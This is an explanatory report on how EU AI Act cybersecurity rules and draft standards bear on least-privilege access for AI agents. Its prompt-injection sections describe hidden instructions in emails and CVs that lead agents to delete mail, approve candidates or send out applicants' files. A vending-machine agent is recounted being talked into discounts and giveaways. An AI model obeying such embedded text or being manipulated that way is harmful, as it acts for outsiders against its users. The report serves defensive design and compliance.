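# Least-privilege access control for AI agents under the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements

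## What does it mean to limit an AI agent's privileges outside the model?

An AI agent is an AI system in which a model, usually a large language model, plans steps and carries them out through other software with little human approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) lists agents that answer customers, screen job applications, process invoices and deploy code. Such work requires access to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, and an attacker or an error can make an agent do anything its access permits. Least-privilege access control limits an agent's access to what its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. This limit is outside the model when other software enforces it, so it holds regardless of the model's output.

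The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) makes this a legal matter as well as a technical one. Its strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are classified by their purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring. One of these requirements is cybersecurity. It applies to the provider, which is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The Act does not define an agent, as Nannini and colleagues point out, but agents meet its general definition of an AI system. Providers therefore have to work out what a general requirement means for software that takes actions. The ideas available for this come from computer security, and most are about fifty years old.

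### One tool call

A model on its own produces text. To let it do more, a developer connects it to tools, which the model uses through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request for other software to perform an action, such as reading a file or sending an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this process for Claude models.

1. The application, which is the program the developer built around the model, sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, with the form that the inputs to each must take.
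2. The model returns a block of structured text with the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance a tool that fetches messages and today's date. Nothing has yet happened to the mailbox.
3. The application reads the block and runs the operation. To get into the mailbox it presents a credential, a key or token that proves to the mail service what its holder may do.
4. The mail service checks the credential and returns the messages. The application adds them to the conversation as text and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
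5. The model produces either another tool call, which starts the cycle again, or the finished summary.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same pattern for the company's models, in which the application runs the code. The model receives a description of each tool and the result of each call, but never needs to receive the tool's code or the credential it uses.

Some ordinary software therefore always sits between the model's request and the action, and a developer can put a check there. An enforcement point is software outside the model that an action must pass through and that can refuse the action. In the email example, the application and the mail service could each be one. The developer does not always control the one nearest the model. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and a code-execution service, on its own servers. The operation has usually finished before the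 developer's application sees any record of it, which is too late for a check in the application to stop it.

### Privilege, mediation and the reference monitor

The idea of a checkpoint between a program and the resources it uses goes back to shared mainframes. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to work on one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for an expert panel that no commercial system could do this safely, because the designers had planned for accidents but not for malicious users with legitimate accounts who could write their own programs.

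The panel's answer starts from a table in which each row is a subject, such as a user or a program, and each column is an object, such as a file or a device. Each cell holds the subject's privileges, meaning the actions it has permission to perform on that object (read, write or execute). A reference monitor checks every attempt by any program to use any object against the table. Anderson required the mechanism that does this checking to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. One Honeywell operating system of the day failed the size condition because its supervisor program and supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

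Under these conditions, a language model does not qualify to control access to its own tools. It has billions of numerical weights that nobody can test exhaustively, and the text it reads changes its behavior, so anyone who can supply text can tamper with it. A small program that checks a tool call against a list has neither problem.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles based on experience at the time. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege, which matters to anyone who must document a system.

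Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" advises skepticism toward systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since that result may be out of date. An agent has this problem if it obtains a token in the morning and still uses it after the user has changed jobs.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults also applies to agents. Access should be denied unless it has been permitted, because mistakes then do less harm. If a developer forgets to grant a permission, the task breaks and somebody notices, whereas a forgotten prohibition can leave a gap open through months of normal use. They treated a violation of any of their eight principles as a symptom of potential trouble and a reason for careful review, so the principles are weaker than legal duties.

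Researchers now apply both principles to tool calls. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) translates them into per-tool permissions, limits on a call's arguments, user confirmation, and isolated environments for running code. The appropriate limits depend on the tool. A read-only search tool may take input from an untrusted web page, but an email tool may need to get the recipient's address from the user or a verified source. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the set of tools visible to the model as the agent's standing authority, and argues for adding a high-risk tool only when the task requires it and someone has authorised it.

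### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A system can check every access correctly and still allow a harmful one. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it a licence to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system found the compiler's licence valid and opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

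Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. This made it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that can be tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. Patches did not help much, because a rule against writing to the system directory would have blocked people with a right to write there, and a rule protecting the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify an object and authorise its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because he did not have one.

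In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in text the model reads so that the agent acts for the attacker. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the documents the agent fetches as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other content. An agent that reads web pages, email or uploaded files may therefore follow instructions from people who have no account on the system and no right to direct it.

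*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) introduced this indirect form of the attack and demonstrated it on Bing's chat service, which then ran on GPT-4. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The model that scores the CV follows the instruction.

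David C's title draws a comparison with an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent that attack because a database can keep commands and data separate by design. He sees no equivalent for current language models, which only predict the next piece of text, and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise finds that markers and written warnings around untrusted text are useful but don't provide a hard security boundary. David C advises assuming that some injections will succeed and designing for the worst case, in which an attacker can do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. Because the developer chooses those tools, the developer also determines how much harm an attacker could do.

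### An agent that summarises email

Nannini and colleagues' simplest example is an email agent, which has to read messages to summarise an inbox but does not need to send or delete any.

Mail services already let developers limit an agent's access through the scope of its credential, which is the set of actions and resources the credential covers. Google offers several scopes for Gmail. One permits viewing messages and settings, another permits sending, and the broadest permits reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting all mail. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs.

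Suppose the assistant receives a message with a hidden instruction to delete everything from the user's bank. A developer might have prepared for this in several ways.

If an agent has the broadest credential, a delete tool and a written instruction, "do not delete", the outcome depends on whether that instruction or some competing text has more influence on the model. Nannini and colleagues call such an instruction "a natural language suggestion" that the model may or may not follow, and deny that it is a security control.

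If the developer leaves the delete tool out of the interface, the model can still write a request to delete, but the application has no operation to carry it out. This is an example of fail-safe defaults, since the developer only has to leave out what the task does not need and does not have to foresee the attack. The application's credential could still be used to delete mail, though, and a bug or a second tool might let the agent use it that way.

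The mail service refuses any deletion requested with a read-only credential, regardless of what the model writes or what mistakes the application contains.

Even the viewing scope gives access to all of the user's messages and settings, when the task concerns only one morning's mail. The narrower scope for labels and headers excludes the message bodies, which the agent needs for a summary. Least privilege in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense would lie somewhere between the two, so a developer who wants it has to add a check in the application, such as a limit on dates.

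David C passes on a stricter rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger may not send or delete the user's mail, so an agent reading a stranger's message should have no tool for either. Taken literally, the rule also stops the agent from reading the user's other messages alongside the stranger's, which it must do to summarise an inbox. Few useful agents could follow the rule to the letter, but it is useful for showing how much trust even a modest design extends to outsiders.

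### Three problems for a provider

Nannini and colleagues hold that a provider applying the Act's cybersecurity requirement to agents must keep an agent's actions within the access rights of the user who makes the request, enforce access control at a level the model cannot circumvent, and constrain open-ended abilities such as running arbitrary code. They infer these three measures from the requirement that high-risk systems resist unauthorised use and manipulation.

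Users' rights become a problem as soon as several people share an agent. If a company's mail assistant holds a single credential for every mailbox, a junior employee can ask for a summary of the finance director's correspondence, and the mail service will return the messages because the credential is valid. This is the same failure as the Tymshare compiler's, and it requires no hidden text or outside attacker. The read-only scope does not prevent it either, because the harm comes from reading the messages. The software has to identify the person the agent is working for and apply that person's limits, as Anderson already required of programs on the Air Force's machines.

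Developers keep the model from bypassing the check by limiting what the agent can access. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, shows how a present-day reference monitor works. The application installs rules for a user's task, the agent proposes tool calls, and the monitor checks each one before execution. The agent may not change the rules, register trusted values or issue approvals, and the developer must protect the monitor and the path from monitor to tool against modification.

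Such a monitor can enforce only the rules it has been given, and it relies on developers to describe correctly what each tool does and which sources can be trusted. If an attacker has altered the company's address book, the monitor in *Agenra* will follow its rules, look up the recipient there, and approve the wrong address.

Code execution is hard to constrain because a program can do almost anything. A tool name like "read messages" describes what will happen, but "run this program" reveals little, so checking the name doesn't help much. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for tools that include a command line and control of a whole desktop. If the email agent has a command line on a machine that stores the broad mail credential in a file, a successful injection can have it write a short program that calls the mail service's delete function directly. Leaving out the delete tool would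 not prevent this, but a read-only credential would. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can run without reaching the rest of the system. Code is unrestricted inside the sandbox, so the agent's real privileges are the files, network connections and credentials that the developer has put there.

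## What does the AI Act require, and does it amount to least privilege?

The measures that Nannini and colleagues derive from the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, and the article they rely on does not mention agents, tools or privileges. A provider therefore has to work out whether its agent is high-risk, and then whether a general duty to resist attacks means giving the agent only the permissions it needs.

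### When an agent is high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of such products, if the product laws in Annex I require an outside body to assess the product. A clinical agent that suggests diagnoses qualifies this way if it meets the definition of a medical device. The second covers a closed list of uses in Annex III, in eight areas that include employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services such as credit.

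An agent's classification depends on what it is used for, not on its architecture. Nannini and colleagues compare an agent that screens CVs with one that summarises meeting notes. Both may be the same model calling tools in the same way, but the first must meet every requirement for high-risk systems and the second only transparency rules. By this test, an ordinary email assistant is outside Article 15, the Act's cybersecurity requirement. Its provider still has good security reasons to use a read-only credential, and data protection law may add others.

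Their recruitment agent is a better test case. It screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews and drafts rejection emails. To do this, it connects to an applicant database, a calendar, an email service and the employer's internal personnel records.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system under Annex III only by its provider's intended purpose, so a provider cannot take a recruitment agent out of the high-risk class by having a person approve each decision. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor enough to be exempt, such as a narrow procedural step or preparatory work. A system that profiles people cannot use this exemption, and scoring CVs is likely to involve profiling.

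Splitting the work among several agents does not avoid high-risk classification either, because the Commission would treat them as one system if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. An agent that only books meeting rooms could fall outside that classification if it is genuinely separable and does not influence decisions about individuals.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. If a provider presents its agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft treats the agent as high-risk, especially where its capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service does not count if the marketing promotes the excluded use. Nannini and colleagues advise platform operators to restrict the intended purpose by contract and technical means, or to design for the strictest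 rules they can foresee. Access limits may therefore help a provider at the classification stage, before Article 15 applies, because an agent that cannot open personnel files is a less plausible recruitment tool.

### The wording of Article 15

Paragraph 1 of the adopted text, given on the European Commission's help page *Article 15*, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Providers choose an agent's tools and credentials during design, but those choices change later, so the requirement needs to cover both stages. A recruitment agent that was secure with access to a calendar may no longer be secure once someone connects it to payroll.

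Paragraph 5 sets out the cybersecurity requirement in three sentences. The first requires high-risk systems to withstand unauthorised third parties who try "to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Of these terms, "use" fits agents best. For example, if a candidate hides an instruction in a CV and the screening agent emails the other candidates' files to a stranger, the attacker has changed the agent's use from screening candidates to copying data.

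The second sentence requires technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so it sets no fixed level of protection. An agent that can read the CVs for one vacancy needs less protection than one that can change salaries.

The third sentence deals with vulnerabilities specific to AI. Where appropriate, the provider's solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The list does not name prompt injection. Prompt injection fits the description of a malicious input if obeying a stranger's instruction counts as a mistake. If it does not, the model's inability to separate instructions from data could count as a flaw. An unnecessary permission is a weakness that any software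 can have, so the paragraph's first two sentences are a better basis for removing it than the third.

Recital 76 helps interpret the Act's cybersecurity requirements, although recitals do not create duties of their own. According to the recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, attackers may target AI-specific assets such as training data and trained models, or exploit weaknesses in the system's other digital assets or the "underlying ICT infrastructure". Providers should therefore take suitable measures, "such as security controls", and take that infrastructure into account as appropriate. Access control is one of the most common security controls, and an agent's credentials and the services that accept them are digital assets or infrastructure. The recital thus supports protecting more than the model itself, but it does not prescribe any particular control.

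The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended many parts of the Act but left the wording of Article 15 unchanged. It added a rule that lets some systems meet the article's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images, and a recital lists example safeguards, including refusal training, output controls and usage restrictions. The Omnibus has no comparable list for agents' permissions. This omission makes it difficult to argue that the legislature prescribed least privilege without naming it, though it doesn't mean that providers may ignore permissions.

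### From resisting attacks to minimal access

Most of the draft standards were confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote, so they inferred from the Act what any standard would need to cover. They argue that a standard for systems that use tools must, "by the logic of the requirement itself", deal with privilege management in the system's architecture. They describe such claims as "analytical implications" rather than reports of what the drafts contain.

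They also attribute the cybersecurity requirement to Article 15(4), but in the adopted text paragraph 4 covers robustness and the cybersecurity requirement is in Article 15(5). iTeh's *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry for the draft cybersecurity standard, describes the standard's scope in words taken almost directly from paragraph 5. The error doesn't undermine their reasoning about attackers, but the two paragraphs apply to different events and set different levels of protection.

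To get from Article 15(5) to least privilege, a provider has to accept five claims:

1. A high-risk agent must withstand outsiders who try to alter its use.
2. Some prompt injections will get past the agent's model.
3. The provider therefore needs protection outside the model.
4. This protection must include limits on the agent's access, in software that the model cannot bypass.
5. The limits must be as narrow as the task allows.

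The first claim comes from the text, but the text leaves unclear who counts as an unauthorised third party. A job candidate is allowed to submit a CV, and in that sense is authorised to deal with the system. The better reading is that "unauthorised" refers to altering the system's use, which no candidate has permission to do. If permission to submit a document were enough to make someone authorised, paragraph 5 would not cover an attack by anyone the employer invited to send one, and documents are an obvious route for prompt injection. The Commission's draft guidelines don't settle the point because they deal only with classification.

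David C's advice supports the technical claim that some injections will succeed. The legal consequence is less obvious, because a provider might respond that it has used the best available model and that the law cannot require more than the state of the art.

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that the cybersecurity duty applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its components, such as the model. Techniques for securing models have limitations, but a system may still comply if measures outside the model effectively reduce the risks. The report recommends that providers assess the security risks of the system's design and combine established cybersecurity practices with controls specific to AI.

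On this reading, an agent's provider does not have to wait for a model that resists every injection, since limits on tools and credentials can make up for some of the model's weakness. However, the provider cannot excuse a weak system on the grounds that no better model exists. The Centre warned that outside measures may not always be enough, and that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies. Its report analysed the Commission's proposal, not the final Act, and does not bind courts. Its main point still holds, though, because the adopted Article 15(5) also places the duty on "high-risk AI systems" and mentions the model only in its list of attacks.

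A provider that needs protection outside the model still has to choose what kind. It could filter incoming documents, require a person to confirm each email, monitor the agent's actions for anything unusual, or keep backups. Article 15(5) refers to detecting and responding to attacks as well as preventing them, so all of these could contribute to compliance. But each leaves the agent with the dangerous permission and relies on something else to catch its misuse. Removing an unneeded permission takes little work and protects against attacks that nobody has foreseen. If a recruitment agent has no reason to delete applications, its provider would struggle to explain why a filter and an alarm were appropriate when it could have removed the delete function.

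Minimal access is the hardest of the five claims to derive from the text. Least privilege limits access to the minimum needed, whereas Article 15(5) requires measures proportionate to the risks. The two standards lead to the same result where an unneeded permission could cause serious harm, such as reading every employee's file or sending email to any address, but they differ where the permission is almost harmless. If the recruitment agent can also read the office's public holiday calendar, for example, its provider has violated least privilege but has probably not breached the Act.

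Article 15(5) and least privilege also differ on permissions that a task needs. If a hidden instruction makes the agent rank one candidate first, the agent has used only its permission to rank. The task needs that permission, so it cannot be removed to prevent the attack. The attacker has still altered the system's output, which Article 15(5) covers. Compliance can therefore require more than least privilege for necessary permissions, though it can require less for trivial ones.

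So Article 15(5) does not contain a rule of least privilege. It has the more limited effect of making the provider of a high-risk agent justify each permission that an attacker could use to do real damage, and the provider would struggle to justify one that the task does not need. The same reasoning leads with more certainty to enforcing permissions outside the model, because an instruction in the prompt fails when an outsider has gained influence over the model, which is the situation paragraph 5 addresses.

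### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also misuse their access without being attacked. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked for them. Anthropic later improved the set-up, but at the Wall Street Journal's offices the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Its users talked to it through the channel provided for them. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, but other agents with a budget can fail in similar ways. A spending limit and a minimum price in the ordering software would have reduced the losses regardless of what the model decided.

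Article 15(5) does not fit these events well. It covers attempts by third parties to exploit vulnerabilities, which might include a customer deliberately manipulating the agent. But the agent could order live fish with no third party, attempt or vulnerability involved.

Suppose the recruitment agent misunderstands a request to tidy up a vacancy and deletes half of the applications. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. The paragraph does not mention permissions, but withholding the delete permission would have prevented the loss of the applications.

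Paragraph 4 is in some ways a better basis for least privilege than paragraph 5. Its standard, "as resilient as possible", is more demanding than paragraph 5's "appropriate", and it matches Saltzer and Schroeder's aim of limiting the damage from accidents and errors. However, it is unclear whether a bad decision by a model that is otherwise working normally counts as an error or fault. Gardhouse and colleagues find that robustness is the Act's closest concept to the problem of unreliable agents, though they consider the Act's performance measures a poor fit for agents in general. A recital of the Omnibus gives some support for a broad reading, because it lists "unpredictable model behaviour" separately from attacks by third parties among the risks that the high-risk requirements address.

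Risk management under Article 9 covers both kinds of event. According to Nannini and colleagues, the provider must run a continuous process that addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. They conclude that a provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory would reveal unneeded permissions, and the provider would then have to address the risks they create. Article 9 does not require a particular solution either, but it makes it hard for a provider to claim that it never considered what the agent could do.

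Article 14 requires that people be able to supervise the system in a way that suits its risks, degree of autonomy and context. Nannini and colleagues propose sorting an agent's actions into a hierarchy of domain, business process, type of decision and individual action. For example, a rejection email to a job applicant would inherit the risk rating of rejection decisions in recruitment. The software would combine that rating with live information, such as the model's confidence, to decide how closely a person should be involved. Human oversight could stop a harmful action, but the agent would still have permission to take it, and a tired reviewer might approve it.

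The most awkward case is an employee who asks an agent for information she is not allowed to see. If a manager asks the recruitment agent for a colleague's disciplinary record, it is doubtful that she counts as an "unauthorised third party", since she works for the organisation that uses the system. Nannini and colleagues' measure on users' access rights is meant for this situation, but Article 15(5) supports it less well than it supports their other two measures. Data protection law is probably a firmer basis for the measure, because the harm is the disclosure of personal data to someone with no right to it.

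Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that the Act devotes relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, whereas the code of practice for general-purpose AI models contains extensive requirements for cybersecurity and misuse prevention. That code is voluntary and applies to companies that supply models, which usually do not choose which database a recruitment agent can open or what the agent's credential covers. The company that controls this access has to work from the more general wording of Article 15.

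Their criticism is compatible with the Joint Research Centre's analysis. The Centre describes how much of the system the duty covers, while Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act contains little about agents in particular. They also argue that the Act rests on the assumption that systems have clear boundaries and stable risks when they are deployed. An agent's permissions make that assumption harder to sustain, because a customer can quickly connect a new tool after deployment and change what a successful attack could do.

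### When the duty applies

The high-risk requirements, including Article 15, do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for systems covered through Annex I. The European Parliament and Council postponed these dates in the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
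|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Guides that give August 2026 for high-risk systems are therefore out of date. The legislature delayed the date because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

The requirements apply to systems already on the market before the relevant starting date only if their design changes significantly after it, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer could therefore be using a recruitment agent in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 15, because its provider launched it in November 2027 and has not changed the design. It is unclear whether giving an agent a new tool counts as a significant change. There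 is a good case that it should, because permission to send emails or edit personnel records can change an agent's risks more than a new model does.

There is still little guidance on the substance of Article 15. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on 19 May 2026, and its summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, says the consultation ends on 23 July. The draft is not binding, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements themselves. The Omnibus confirms that these will cover Articles 8 to 15 but sets no specific deadline for them. The Omnibus also adds the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, without defining it, in a list of codes that specify which kinds of system an assessment body is qualified to examine.

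In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no guidance from the EU's AI Office specifically on agents or autonomous tool use, and the Commission's help desk called its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has given more concrete guidance on access in general. Its cybersecurity guideline includes an annex on access policies for high-risk systems, with separate parts for providers and deployers.

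## Which technical standard covers an agent's access rights?

No standard yet gives a provider legal certainty about an agent's permissions. The closest candidate is prEN 18282, a draft that supports Article 15(5) of the AI Act, but it leaves conventional cybersecurity, including most access control, to other standards. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires access control and offers another way to satisfy Article 15, but it may not cover agents that run purely as web services.

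### How a standard gains legal effect

Harmonised standards turn general legal duties into requirements that an engineer can test. The Commission sent standardisation request M/613 for the AI Act to CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies for general and electrotechnical standards. Their joint committee on AI drafts the standards, with contributions from more than 1,000 experts, according to Nannini and colleagues. National standards bodies then comment and vote on each draft in a public enquiry. If the vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish the text, and its prefix changes from "prEN" to "EN".

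The standard takes legal effect under the AI Act when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, not when it is first published. From then on, authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Providers may comply in another way, but they must then show that their solutions satisfy the wording of the Act.

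A standard may cover only part of a requirement, so each draft ends with an Annex ZA that relates its clauses to the articles of the Act. EN 18286 already has legal effect because the Commission cited it in October 2026. Nannini and colleagues report that its enquiry draft requires a provider to identify every requirement that applies to its system and choose how to meet each one. A company that builds a recruitment agent would therefore have to address cybersecurity as part of this procedure. But EN 18286 supports Article 17, on quality management systems, so following it creates no presumption that the agent's credentials comply with the Act.

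### What prEN 18282 contains

CEN and CENELEC sent their draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), to enquiry in May 2026. It names Article 15(5) as the provision it supports and sets out a sequence of steps for the provider, from describing the system's circumstances to documenting the result. The table applies these steps to the recruitment agent, using illustrative examples that do not come from the draft.

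| Clause | Subject | Example for a recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Relevant circumstances, including assets and deployment | Strangers write the CVs, and the agent can open every applicant's file |
| 7 | Vulnerabilities | The model cannot reliably separate instructions from the text of a CV |
| 8 | Threats | A candidate hides an instruction in a CV |
| 9 | Risks | The agent emails other candidates' files to that candidate |
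| 10 | Measures | The email tool refuses attachments from the applicant database |
| 11 | Testing | Testers submit CVs with hidden instructions and check whether any file leaves the system |
| 12 | Documentation | The provider records its reasoning and tells employers how to configure the agent |

The draft's results feed into the risk management process that the provider already runs for the whole AI system under Article 9, rather than into a separate system.

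Clause 10, on measures, follows the five items listed in Article 15(5), from data poisoning to model flaws. For each item, the draft has subclauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. "Control" here has the narrow meaning of a measure "intended to limit, contain, or manage the consequences" of threats or attacks over time.

Least privilege fits that definition well. A read-only credential limits what a model can do after following a stranger's instruction, though it doesn't stop the model from following it. For model poisoning, the heading on control adds the words "impact limitation". A provider could therefore fit permission limits into the draft's scheme, although no heading in its table of contents mentions access, permissions or privileges.

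The CEN-CENELEC draft addresses prompt injection more explicitly than the Act does. It defines an indirect prompt injection as an attack that embeds instructions in data that an AI system later processes, in order to influence the system's behavior "contrary to its intended use". An instruction hidden in a CV meets this definition. Article 15(5) leaves open whether a model that carries out such an instruction has made a "mistake", but a provider that follows the draft doesn't have to resolve that question.

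The draft is less clear about which measures apply to prompt injection. Clause 10.3 covers adversarial attacks and "model evasion". The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, such as noise added to an image, which is not much like a sentence of instructions. Model evasion is a broader term for any attack that alters the system's correct behavior on particular inputs. If it includes prompt injection, clause 10.3 gives providers a full set of measures to work through. Otherwise the relevant text is probably clause 10.6, "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)".

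Clause 10.6 is short, according to the contents list of DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the edition published by the German standards institute. It has no subclauses, and clause 11 starts on the same page, while the five attacks before it take up about two pages each. The free preview of the draft ends among the definitions, so only people who buy the draft or take part in the standards work can read the wording of 10.6. Judging by its length, the clause could include a rule on permissions, but probably not a full treatment of tools, credentials and agents that delegate to other agents. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked for more transparency in how such standards are made.

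Nannini and colleagues worked with earlier drafts, from January 2026. They report in their table of agent types that the prEN 18282 draft uses the read-only email agent as an example and explicitly flags open-ended code execution as a risk. If the table is accurate, the drafters had least privilege in mind and applied it to agents.

However, the committee may have changed either passage before May, and an example's force depends on where it appears in the standard. Annex A of the enquiry draft includes a part called "Examples of measures", but the annex is informative, so it explains the standard without adding requirements. If the email agent example is in that annex, a provider could give its own agent permission to delete mail and still conform. The provider would have to justify that permission if the example instead illustrates a requirement in clause 10.

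There are also reasons to expect gaps in the standards. Nannini and colleagues point out that detailed surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late for the drafting cycle and had not influenced the January texts. They also cite a report by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

### Is access control specific to AI?

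According to its introduction, prEN 18282 "focuses exclusively on AI-specific cybersecurity aspects", and conventional requirements for the supporting infrastructure "remain applicable but are outside the scope of this document". The draft defines conventional cybersecurity as "non-AI-specific cybersecurity", which does not help a provider tell the two apart.

Most of the software that limits an agent's access is older than language models. A mail service that rejects a deletion because the credential is read-only would reject the same request from any other program. On a narrow reading, prEN 18282 does not cover credentials, scopes and user accounts, because they are conventional security.

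Other passages in the draft support a broader reading. The introduction lists the interaction of models and data with their operational environment as one of the draft's subjects, and a note to the definitions lists system interfaces among the components of an AI system. The set of tools a provider offers to a model is such an interface.

CEN-CENELEC also define an "operational vulnerability" as an exploitable weakness in a system's environment, configuration or use. Configuration includes "integration settings that influence model behaviour". An unneeded delete tool fits this wording, because the tool's description is part of the model's input and may lead the model to call it. An overly broad credential fits less well, since it is never part of that input. It could still be a weakness in the environment, which the draft defines as all the long-term physical, digital and organisational factors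 that influence the system's cybersecurity.

One sensible division separates the decision about access from the mechanism that enforces it. How much access to give a model that strangers can manipulate is a question specific to AI, but any mail service has to check tokens correctly, store keys safely and cancel them on time, whether or not an AI agent uses it. A provider would then use prEN 18282 to decide that the recruitment agent must not send applicants' files to outside addresses, and ordinary security standards to make sure the software enforces that decision. The public part of the draft is compatible with this division but does not spell it out.

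The OWASP AI Exchange, a public guide to AI security, gives some idea of the thinking behind prEN 18282. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, says in *General controls* that the Exchange contributed a substantial part of the standard and that the Exchange's founder, Rob van der Veer, is a co-editor. This is OWASP's own account, and it does not identify which passages came from the Exchange.

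The OWASP guide has a control called "least model privilege", which applies least privilege to what a model can do or access. Its example is an email summariser with read-only access, limited to messages its user may read. Nannini and colleagues report such a similar example from the January draft that the two probably have a common origin.

OWASP's advice also resembles the measures that Nannini and colleagues derive from the Act. An AI system should act with the rights of the person or service it is working for, and the provider should then limit those rights to what reasonably foreseeable uses require. Developers should avoid putting authorisation rules in instructions to a generative model. Where an agent runs code, OWASP suggests replacing arbitrary code with a limited set of operations, deleting commands from the operating system, or isolating the code from the rest of the network.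 If the final standard required all of this, following it would come close to practising least privilege.

However, OWASP classifies least model privilege as an information security control and matches it to a provision on privileged access rights in ISO/IEC 27002, a general security standard. OWASP says the provision "covers this control fully", but adds that whoever assigns privileges to a model has to bear in mind that it may behave in unwanted ways. A committee that shared this view and wanted to cover only what is specific to AI might give the subject just a sentence or two, which would be consistent with the brevity of clause 10.6.

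The standard's scope determines how much protection it gives a provider. Article 15(5) applies to the whole AI system, and recital 76 adds the underlying infrastructure. If Annex ZA of the final standard lists only the part of Article 15(5) on AI-specific vulnerabilities as covered, a provider that follows every clause will still have to justify its agent's credentials separately. If the annex lists the whole paragraph, the provider has a better argument for the presumption of conformity, but would be relying on a standard that openly leaves conventional security to other standards. EU law allows formal objections to harmonised standards that do not entirely satisfy the requirements they support, and an omission of this kind would be an obvious ground for one.

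### Alternative measures

The introduction to prEN 18282 also sets out four principles for applying the standard. Under Principle 3, providers can use an alternative measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if they justify the choice in the technical documentation. The principle allows this because AI security techniques are still developing and are not equally mature for every kind of system.

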